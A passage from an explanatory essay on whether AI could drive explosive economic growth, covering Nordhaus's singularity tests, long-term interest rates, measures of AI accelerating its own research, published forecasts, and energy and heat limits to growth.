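The figure of 0.32 for returns to research comes from decades in which people did the research and the number of researchers grew by a few per cent a year. In its strongest part, the essay expects returns to fall towards zero if machines multiply research effort many times over, unless there is a major breakthrough. If the figure fell to 0.1, κ would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. If it fell to zero, growth could not accelerate without some other source of improvement. No one has observed an economy in which research effort rose a hundredfold in a few years, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Davidson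 allows for both possibilities and notes that returns might improve if machines help researchers search more effectively.

Two of the essay's other arguments are weaker. The first is that in Qatar, a nearly unlimited supply of migrants has made each extra worker worth very little to employers. But Qatar added workers much faster than everything they work with, whereas in the models, factories, equipment and machine workers can grow together. The second is that someone must buy what the machines make, and consumers have limited time and appetites. Spending on new machines also counts as output, so output could grow faster than consumption for a while, but investors would have little reason to keep building factories for products that nobody wanted.

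The Foundation for American Innovation essay predicts that AI will raise growth, possibly dramatically, through many separate waves of adoption before growth settles at a steady rate higher than today's. It finds sustained growth of 30% a year hard to imagine, partly because property rights, courts and regulators could not survive that pace in their present form. It argues that China's growth record offers little reassurance, since a passenger can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be fatal.

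## Tests for an approaching acceleration, and what forecasters expect

If machines were about to replace labour on the scale that explosive growth requires, several measurable things should change first. Output per worker would rise faster each year, owners of machines would receive a growing share of national income, and computers and software would make up more of the capital stock. Investors who expected this would demand higher interest rates on thirty-year loans. Economists have looked for each of these signs. So far, the evidence of acceleration is stronger within AI research than in national statistics or bond prices.

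### Nordhaus's tests of the US economy

Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his two-input model, growth takes off because computers and software replace labour. He worked out how the national accounts would change as the economy approached a singularity, and compared these predictions with US data up to 2014 or 2015.

| Test | What his model predicts | What US data showed | Result |
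|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | Close to 1, on an unknown side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Keeps rising | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Fell slowly after 1960, then nearly level | Negative |
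| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Mismeasured productivity | Fast gains in industries that use computers | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021. Its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, keeps the tentative conclusion that the singularity is not near and offers the tests as early warning signs. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published version, lists two further signs that were missing. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing, when it should have been speeding up if a singularity were approaching.

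The first test is the most important in theory but the least informative in practice. For information capital alone, Nordhaus found an elasticity of substitution with other inputs above 1, which favours acceleration, but the elasticity for computer equipment may have dropped below 1 after 2000. The second test is the central one, but passing it would not prove that machines were the reason, because a good decade for productivity can have many causes.

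The mismeasurement test addresses the argument, made by Google's chief economist Hal Varian and others, that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agrees that statisticians undercount some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if a bank buys computers that are much better than the statistics show, it produces more from what looks like the same equipment, so the missing gain appears as productivity growth in banking. Industries outside information technology showed no general speed-up in productivity growth.

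Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that get cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, the share of spending on those goods tended to fall slightly, which slowed total consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the combined share of six categories linked to information technology rose as their prices fell.

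#### How far to trust the extrapolation

Nordhaus uses the two positive tests to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. That share was about 40% at the end of his data. If it rises 0.47 percentage points a year, it will reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

A straight line looks like a crude way to forecast something that is supposed to accelerate, but his own model gives nearly the same date. In the model, capital's share divided by labour's share is proportional to

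(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K/L is quality-adjusted capital per worker and σ is the elasticity of substitution, 1.25 in his simulation. The exponent is then 0.2. Going from a 40% share to an 80% share raises the ratio from 2/3 to 4, which is sixfold, so K/L must rise by a factor of 6⁵, or about 7,800. If K/L grows by 10% a year, that takes 94 years, and capital's share begins by rising 0.46 points a year, almost exactly what Nordhaus observed.

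The date therefore depends on quality-adjusted capital continuing to grow at the same rate. If it grew 20% a year, the wait would fall to 49 years, and if it doubled every year, to 13. The calculation also treats all capital as if it were computers, which overstates how fast the actual capital stock improves.

The rise in capital's share is weaker evidence than it looks, because some economists trace much of it to housing and measurement errors. Nordhaus regards his figures as an upper bound.

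Participants in the forum discussion objected more broadly that the tests rely on a small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about how technology works. One of them still took the results as evidence against an early singularity and put the chance of one before 2100 at under 50%. He expected periods of slow growth to persist and thought this alone should delay Roodman's projected date by at least 20 to 40 years.

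The tests would work best if machines replaced people gradually and always with the same ease, and would give less warning of a new kind of machine. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, growth jumps once a machine can do a person's job cheaply, and the capital share in earlier decades need not show any sign of this. Negative results up to 2015 are good evidence that ordinary computers were not starting an economic singularity, but much weaker evidence about AI systems that did not exist at the time.

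*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) proposes another sign to watch for in official US data: an upward curve in the productivity of new capital, which has not appeared in the 75 years since the war. According to this paper, electrification, automation, computers and the internet kept investment going by making capital cheaper for a given output, but none made new capital more capable per dollar. If AI raised the productivity of new capital by 1% a year, the curve would appear and the growth rate would nearly double within the life of the equipment, about 13 years. The test can't show whether this is happening until AI has been used on a large scale for years.

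### Building data centres is not the same as raising productivity

The largest change bearing on these tests since 2015 has been the construction of AI data centres. A data centre counts towards output in the year it is built, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they invested in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The increase of $315 billion is about 1% of US output.

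If the companies spent all of the extra money on American goods and labour, it would add about one percentage point to US growth in 2026. Much of it goes on imported chips, which add nothing to American output. If half the money goes abroad, it adds half a point. If the companies then spend another $725 billion in 2027, that spending adds nothing to that year's growth, because growth depends on the change in spending. To add the same amount again in 2027, they would have to spend more than $1 trillion.

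The effect on productivity comes later and depends on how customers use AI. A law firm's payment for an AI service is a cost to the firm, and total output rises only if the firm produces more or needs fewer other inputs. A country could therefore have a construction boom and fast growth in AI companies' revenue without any gain in output in the rest of the economy.

Building data centres can also turn some of Nordhaus's tests positive even if AI replaces no workers. More computers raise information capital as a share of all capital, and may raise capital relative to output. They also raise capital's share of income, because the usual measure includes depreciation, and computers depreciate quickly. Productivity growth in industries that buy AI, such as law, medicine and retail, is a better sign because construction does not raise it directly.

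The spending does show that some companies expect large returns. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes work by Wachter and Wachter (2026) that infers high expected growth from big technology companies' investment, though with great uncertainty. But companies can overestimate demand, and each may be investing mainly to avoid falling behind the others.

### What long-term interest rates imply

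Lenders to governments have less reason than technology companies to favour AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or human extinction. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in thirty years, or dead by then, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

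A standard formula expresses the idea:

r ≈ ρ + p + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ measures impatience, p is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless, and g is the expected growth of consumption. The number γ, which economists often set at about 2, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With γ at 2, if people became certain that consumption would grow by 10% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate would rise by 2 × 8 = 16 percentage points. If they expected the faster growth only in the second half of a 30-year loan, the 30-year rate would rise by about 8 points.

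Actual rates are far below that. In an online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

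Low interest rates count strongly against the idea that investors are sure of explosive growth, but only weakly against the idea that they think it possible. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, within 30 years, money will be worthless to them because they are dead or because everything is abundant. They would pay 20% less for a bond that pays out in 30 years. That would raise the bond's annual interest rate by only about 0.7 percentage points, which ordinary changes in inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. A 50% chance would raise it by about 2.3 points.

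#### Whether rates would rise at all

Critics also dispute the direction of the effect. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, but growth from entirely new products might lower that value less than growth that brings more of the same.

The formula also treats everyone as one average person. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that drops this assumption. In his model, AI able to do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In his earlier model, by contrast, interest rates rise substantially before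 the technology arrives. Each household's share of the machine workforce in that model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. The effect on interest rates in these models depends on who gains from AI and who holds the bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi studied how long-term US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The result held when they dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

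Under the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. It is odd that better AI would do either, and they mention three other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save more, the people who set bond prices may expect to lose, or investors may think that AI will improve the government's finances. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

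It is also unclear how much of the effect lasted. Thirty lasting falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to 3 points, but long-term US yields were no lower at the end of 2025 than in late 2022. Either other forces pushed yields back up or much of the effect faded after six weeks. The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It also weakens the interest-rate test, because if good news about AI lowers yields, low yields are not evidence that investors expect little from AI.

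### How long acceleration can pass for steady growth

Even perfect data might not reveal an acceleration early. Li and colleagues ask how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating progress in AI software from steady progress. In their model, improvements arrive at random moments, and each makes the software better by the same percentage. The average wait between improvements stays the same if progress is steady, but if it is accelerating, each improvement slightly shortens the average wait for the next.

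The observer has unrealistic advantages. He sees every improvement and the exact time it arrives, knows how fast they came at the start, and knows exactly how strong an acceleration to look for. He decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. When the acceleration per improvement is small, the number he needs is about

3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

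The formula can be applied to an example Li and colleagues use elsewhere, in which software starts out doubling every 4.5 months. If progress comes in steps of 5%, the observer needs about 45 improvements to detect the acceleration. By then the software is about nine times better, and a little over 40% of the expected time to the singularity remains, or roughly seven months. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs eight or nine. After nine doublings the software is 512 times better, and about 9% of the expected time remains, or less than two months. The warning is shorter because larger steps give the observer fewer chances to notice that the gaps between improvements are shrinking.

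A real observer would do worse. If he does not know the starting rate, he probably needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If he does not know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number is enough, because any given number would miss some accelerations that are too weak. He would also see papers, products and press releases instead of a clean list of improvements.

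Li and colleagues calculate when a government must begin preparing if it needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of being ready. With doubling-sized steps, it must begin while the software still takes at least 5.6 months to double. In their example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so the government is late before the observer collects any data.

Growth in the whole economy would accelerate more slowly. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, with B at 0.55 and a starting rate of 3%, the economy grows by an average of about 3.6% a year over the first 20 years. If ordinary booms and recessions move yearly growth by about 2 percentage points either way, chance alone can shift a 20-year average by about 0.45 points, so the gap is weak evidence of acceleration at most. After 30 years the average is 4.1%, and the gap is about three times as large as chance would usually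 produce. At that point, growth is still some 25 years from reaching 30%. A slow acceleration that starts from today's rate could therefore be detected in time to react, but one that starts in a fast-moving field such as software might not be.

### Whether the research loop is already turning

If acceleration begins in AI research, signs of it should appear there before they appear in economic output. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how close AI is to driving its own progress. They ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress could be speeding up today without meeting this test, because companies keep adding both people and computers.

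Their basic model has two loops. The first is the one in ordinary research, where better methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find. The second, the core loop, runs through AI itself: better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the percentage change in the flow of improvements when existing algorithms get 1% better, b is the percentage change in that flow when AI becomes 1% more capable, and c is the percentage gain in capability from 1% better algorithms. Studies of past software research put a below 1, so without the core loop progress would fade unless research effort grew. Suppose a is 0.2. The core loop then has to contribute more than 0.8, which it does if b is 1 and c is 0.9, but not if c is 0.5.

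Cunningham and colleagues then make the condition measurable with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since AI coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain multiplies productivity by 2.4, while a 15% gain multiplies it by 4. So AI already speeds up AI research considerably, but on this estimate progress would not keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computers.

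The main weakness of the 9% estimate is that it relies on engineers' reported productivity gains. Engineers may misjudge how much faster they work, and faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that research was limited by coding. Experiments also need computing power, which more capable agents do not supply. The gain could also be confined to what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, and have little effect on the rest of the economy. However, the gain has been increasing and could cross the threshold before anyone revises the estimate. Even then, the acceleration might last only until some input ran short.

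AI companies publish their own measures. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation ran 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, and that staff were delegating more complex tasks. The ratio measures how long the agents ran, so three days spent on a failed experiment count as much as three days that lead to a discovery. OpenAI notes that some of the increase reflects extra computing power, and that people still steer the work and delay it at some points.

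OpenAI's mathematical results show why output is also hard to count. On 6 October 2026 it released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal AI model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. A count of discoveries could reasonably start from the 722 manuscripts or from the 372 families of related results they belong to, but neither figure is a count of results that outside mathematicians have confirmed.

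Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish to settle the question: how fast algorithms improve inside their laboratories, how they divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances their AI systems produce. The group has less of a commercial stake than the companies do. Its lead author works at METR, which helped to fund the study. Basil Halperin, a co-author, also co-wrote two other works on explosive growth, the interest-rate paper and the model of linked research sectors, so the three are not fully independent.

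### Forecasts, scenarios and who makes them

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) used five studies to construct paths for world income per person up to 2050. One path shows an intelligence explosion and another shows human extinction. The others range from modest growth to an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

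O'Neill and his co-authors attribute most of the disagreement to whether forecasters assume AGI will arrive. AI researchers generally expect it, and most economists do not. The low estimates also consider only AI models about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023. O'Neill and his co-authors argue that rich countries should stop pursuing growth, but their explanation does not depend on that view.

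In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US productivity by only about 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. About 20% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and he expects firms to find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He multiplies that share by an average cost saving of about 14% per task to get the productivity gain. If firms automated half of all tasks and saved 50% on each, the same calculation would give 25%. His inputs assume a particular kind of AI, so someone who expects much more capable systems can accept his method and still expect a far larger gain.

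| Forecast | What kind of claim it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's two positive tests | Extrapolation of US trends | 20% growth at least a century away |
| Acemoglu | Prediction, assuming AI close to that of 2024 | Productivity up 0.66% over ten years |
| Survey of computer scientists, 2023 | Prediction about machines, not growth | 50% chance by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task |
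| Metaculus, April 2026 | Prediction about machines, not growth | First general AI system in 2032 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Judgement about growth | About an even chance of explosive growth this century |
| Anthropic's most extreme scenario, 2026 | Conditional scenario | Growth of 15% a year |
| Li and colleagues, using one published set of estimates | Conditional calculation about AI software | 74% chance that fully automated research accelerates without limit |

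The claims in the table can be wrong in different ways. The 2023 survey and the Metaculus figure concern what machines will be able to do, and growth would follow only if firms used the machines widely and nothing else held production back. Respondents to the 2023 survey also gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. In a smaller 2024 survey, 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years. These forecasts can also change quickly. In 2020 the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062, 42 years away, and by April 2026 it was six years away. The 30-year shift may reflect real progress, but the forecast could easily move again.

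The 74% in the last row comes from Chan and colleagues (2026), who argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. Their central estimates, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, meet the earlier condition that λ must exceed β, with a ratio of about 1.4. The ratio is uncertain, though, and one estimate gives a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues turned that range into a probability and found that if the loop does accelerate, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. These waiting times start from the point when machines do all the research, which has not yet happened.

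Anthropic's scenario is conditional in a different way, because it traces what would follow from a set of assumptions without saying how likely they are. Its 15% growth rate is therefore not a forecast. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, starts from the observation that estimates of AI's effect on productivity "span orders of magnitude". At 15% a year the economy would double in about five years, which is far faster than frontier economies have grown in modern times but only half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Charles Jones, a co-author, has long argued that tasks machines cannot do may delay the gains, so the paper does not come only from people inclined to expect an explosion.

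Several forecasters have a financial interest in AI. Anthropic sells AI systems, and investors will pay more for a company whose products might transform the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, after publishing their review. Such interests are a reason to check a forecast's assumptions, but they are not evidence that the forecast is false, and people with a stake in AI often know the most about what the latest systems can do. Low forecasts deserve the same scrutiny, because an economist whose method leaves out future models will estimate small effects however fast the models improve.

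## Whether much faster growth would mean a transformed future

People who forecast growth rates usually care about something larger, such as whether people will live, work and hold power in ways that would be unrecognisable today. Writers on advanced AI call such a change transformative. In the broad sense, a change is transformative if it matters as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the narrow sense, it must bring growth to Cotra's threshold of 20–30% a year.

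Neither the agricultural nor the industrial revolution meets the narrow definition of 20–30% growth a year. In Roodman's series, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year for thousands of years after people took up farming, and by less than 1% a year between 1820 and 1870. But a rise to 20–30% would be a similar-sized step. The growth rate rose roughly tenfold between 1500–1700 and 1870–1913, and a rise from 3% to 30% would be another tenfold increase. The narrow definition is useful because anyone with the output figures can check it, but using it means assuming that the next great change will show up in those figures in time to matter.

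### Fast growth without a new way of life

Growth of 30% a year multiplies output about fourteenfold in ten years. Growth of 2% a year takes about 130 years to do the same, roughly the time since the 1890s. If explosive growth brought the same kind of gains as past growth, one decade would bring as much progress as those 130 years. But a growth rate doesn't measure what the extra output consists of.

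China's output grew by about 10% a year for decades, and thirty years at that rate multiplies output seventeenfold. This growth transformed life in China, where many people moved from farms to cities within a generation. For the world as a whole, it mostly spread a way of life that Japan, Europe and the United States already had.

The same thing could in principle happen everywhere. Average income worldwide is a little over a quarter of the American average, so world output would rise between three- and fourfold if everyone reached the American level. If that took five years, the world economy would grow by nearly 30% a year, although everyone would be living in a way that some people already do. Countries probably could not catch up so quickly without machines that would change much else, so this example only illustrates the difference between fast growth and a transformed future and is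 not a forecast.

Very fast growth is better evidence of transformation in countries that have nobody to copy. People would have little use for fourteen times as many cars and dinners, so most of the extra output would have to be things they don't buy now. The historian Ian Morris, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation essay, makes this point about ordinary growth. At 3.5% a year, the world economy would be about thirty times larger in a century, and Morris thinks current resources could not support that without profound changes. The main exception is an economy in which machines mostly build more machines, because output could grow very fast for years while people's daily lives changed little.

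### Transformation without fast growth

A change in who holds power, or in who survives, can transform a society without raising output. The European conquest of the Americas transformed the societies already there, and most of their people died, largely from imported diseases. Yet world output grew by only about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700.

A catastrophe could also come while the economy is still growing at its usual 3% a year. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky lists climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI as serious risks that are hard to quantify. O'Neill and colleagues report that 38% of computer scientists in a large survey saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

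A transfer of power could be just as hard to see in output figures. Nordhaus argues that countries have very strong incentives to develop autonomous weapons, because a lead in military technology can decide a war and governments don't like risking soldiers' lives. He estimates that the United States routinely spends about 5% of its output on defence. If it replaced every soldier with a machine of the same cost, total output would not change, but whoever controlled the machines would no longer depend on soldiers' willingness to obey. In 2017, Nordhaus found that the share of US defence spending that went on pay had risen slightly over two decades, whereas replacing soldiers with machines would have lowered it. That evidence is now old, but pay's share of defence spending is still a good test because it can reveal a shift from soldiers to machines even when total output stays the same.

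### What output statistics leave out

Statisticians measure output by adding up what buyers pay for final goods and services and adjusting for inflation. This leaves out most unpaid work. If a robot took over a family's cooking, cleaning and childcare, output would rise by what the family paid for the robot. The time it saved them would count only if they used it for paid work.

Free goods can make measured output fall even when people are better off. Suppose a free AI service replaces 100 million medical consultations that cost $100 each. Spending on consultations falls by $10 billion. If statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same service at a lower price, inflation-adjusted health care output stays the same. If they leave the free service out, measured health care output falls by $10 billion, even though patients get as much advice as before and have $10 billion to spend on other things.

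New goods cause a different problem, because statisticians measure inflation by comparing the price of the same good in two years, and a new good has no earlier price. They therefore miss much of what people gain when it first appears. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in Europe, died of an infected abscess in 1836, and no amount of money could have bought him an antibiotic. De Long's fourfold adjustment for better products since 1800, which Hanson used, gives an idea of how large the gap may be.

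Even a good that statisticians measure perfectly counts toward growth only in proportion to what people spend on it. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, according to Nordhaus. If people spend 1% of their income on something whose price halves every year, it adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, however much it changes their lives.

Growth figures can also overstate progress. The Foundation for American Innovation essay points out that rich people increasingly compete for status, and that this spending can keep raising output without making people better off on average. An arms race has the same effect. The essay also imagines people who upload their minds into a virtual world, where each can own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity. Production of real goods would collapse while people felt richer than ever, and the essay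 concludes that 30% growth would mean nothing in such a world. That may be right about uploaded minds, but as long as people need food, housing and hospitals, we can still infer a good deal about how they live from a tenfold rise or fall in output.

### How long fast growth could last

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* argues that even today's growth must be temporary:

1. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.
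2. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
3. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
4. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's entire world economy.

He thinks growth will almost certainly slow before then. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar, earlier calculation by Hanson. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years, as it had been doing, Hanson found that it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

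The exact limit matters surprisingly little. The table shows how long an economy could grow at different rates before reaching three possible limits.

| Growth rate | Until output is 1,000 times today's | Until it is a trillion times today's | Until it is 10^70 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 350 years | 1,400 years | 8,100 years |
| 10% a year | 72 years | 290 years | 1,700 years |
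| 30% a year | 26 years | 105 years | 610 years |
| 100% a year | 10 years | 40 years | 230 years |

Raising the limit from a trillion to 10^70 makes growth last less than six times as long. Faster growth also ends sooner, and an economy that doubled every month would reach the higher limit in under 20 years.

*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* is Karnofsky's reply to the many readers who said that a problem ten thousand years away can wait. He tries to see the present as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer today's growth has only just begun. The present rate can last at most about 82 more centuries, so this century is likely to be among the 80 or so fastest-growing in history. This is a good reason not to regard 2% growth as the natural state of the world, but it is no reason to expect growth to explode soon, because growth could also last another five thousand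 years or fade slowly. Limits matter within a lifetime only if growth is already very fast.

#### Energy and heat

Growth would reach Earth's limits much sooner than the galaxy's. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), by the astrophysicist Tom Murphy, reports that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. In a later calculation, Murphy assumed that world energy use, now about 18 trillion watts, grows tenfold every century, or about 2.3% a year. At that rate, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years and the entire output of the Sun in about 1,300, according to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*. The calculation shows that energy use cannot keep growing at its historical rate, though Murphy says it is not a prediction.

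Heat would become a problem even if the energy were free and clean, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by about 1% a year, whatever the source of energy. Their simple model gives the warming ΔT as

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

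where T₀ is the average surface temperature without the waste heat (about 288 kelvin, or 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight and A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. Today Q is only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming.

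| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 83 times | 440 | 190 | 17 |
| 10°C | 870 times | 680 | 300 | 26 |
| Oceans reach boiling point | 10,800 times | 930 | 410 | 35 |

The last column assumes that energy use grows as fast as an explosively growing economy. In that case, waste heat alone would cause dangerous warming after about two decades of explosive growth on Earth. The formula is crude, but when Balbi and Lingam compared it with detailed climate simulations for industrial regions in 2100, it gave slightly less warming than the simulations.

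Engineers could delay the problem in several ways. Solar panels heat the planet only by making its surface darker, so a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight adds about a fifth as much heat as the energy it collects. Industry could also move into space. But cutting the waste heat from each unit of output to a tenth of its present level would delay the problem by 230 years at 1% growth and by less than nine years at 30%.

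#### Whether value needs matter

Economists usually reply that output measures value, which need not rise in step with the use of energy or materials. Nordhaus gives the example of computing. The ENIAC, an early computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, whereas a modern desktop uses about 75 watts for ten trillion operations per second, so the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. He concludes that better use of materials and miniaturisation can overcome the physical limits on accelerating growth.

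The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in a post for Econlib (2009), writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asks why growth of 1% or even 10% couldn't continue forever in simulations if people accept virtual goods in place of real ones. Commenters answered that simulations run on computers, and a given amount of matter and energy can do only so much computing. At some point, a society would have to choose between simulating more people and giving each of them a richer world. Spreading through space would help, but because nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach grows only with the cube of time, much more slowly than exponential growth.

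Progress in computing is also limited. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nordhaus's desktop uses about 7.5 × 10^−12 joules per operation, so even if each operation erased only one bit, computers could become at most about 2.5 billion times more efficient. If the energy per operation halved every two years, they would reach that limit in about 60 years, unless they could avoid erasing information. Many other activities have less room to improve. Murphy notes that efficient lamps may already be close to their theoretical maximum and that people will always need food. If such things are hard to replace, they can hold back the rest of the economy.

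In a rebuttal of Murphy reposted on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith accepts that energy use can't grow forever. But he says economists don't assume it will, since the long run in their models is a few decades. Murphy had also argued that some people would refuse to live in a virtual world. Smith answers that if a hundred people refused and everyone else kept getting richer, the economy would still grow. He also points out that Murphy concedes at the end that knowledge and quality of life could keep improving without more energy, which economists would call growth.

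Smith is right that a limit on energy is not a limit on output, and that arguments about the year 2400 have little bearing on the next few decades of ordinary growth. Murphy's calculation matters more for forecasts of 30% growth, because at that rate even a very large gain in efficiency would delay the energy limit by only a few years. A factory economy growing that fast would have to expand beyond Earth, use far less energy for each unit of output, or stop growing.

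Karnofsky accepts that value could in principle grow without using more atoms, and asks how much value continued growth would require. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, he imagines that one person's best second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who has a year of such seconds. An economy growing at 2% a year would pass that total in about 9,000 years. (His figure is 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Another 1,200 years of growth at that rate would require each of these lives to become about 20 billion times better.

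A commenter in a forum discussion of *This Can't Go On* suggests that value might rise faster than the amount of matter if there are economies of scale in consciousness. One enormous mind might be worth more than many small ones that use the same resources. Nobody can rule this out, but the argument that growth must eventually stop needs only a limit somewhere, and even an enormously higher limit would add only a few thousand years of growth. The argument also assumes that 2% growth means people get 2% more of whatever they value. If output statistics stop tracking value, measured output could keep rising without meaning much.

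### If fast growth ends at a high plateau

Fast growth can change the world even if it must eventually stop and output never becomes infinite. Suppose output grows by 30% a year for ten years and then returns to 2% growth. From then on, the economy stays about 120 years ahead of where steady 2% growth would have taken it. With twenty years of 30% growth, it would be about 245 years ahead.

Much faster growth would differ from ordinary growth mainly in giving people less time to adjust. Countries signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons 23 years after the first nuclear explosion in 1945. At 30% annual growth, the economy would become about 400 times larger in 23 years. Governments might fail to manage fourteenfold growth in a decade even if they can manage it over five generations.

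The Foundation for American Innovation essay rejects forecasts of 30% growth but still predicts a transformed future. It argues that AI will speed up scientific progress and that the future is "destined to look radically different". Living standards would then become extremely high and slowly approach a ceiling, because gains such as curing cancer or automating the service industries can happen only once. The author suspects that people will return to spiritual concerns and more traditional ways of life once their material needs are met. Smith likewise expects growth to end when people are satisfied, perhaps because they learn to change their own desires. Both predictions are guesses about human nature, with no evidence from any society that rich.

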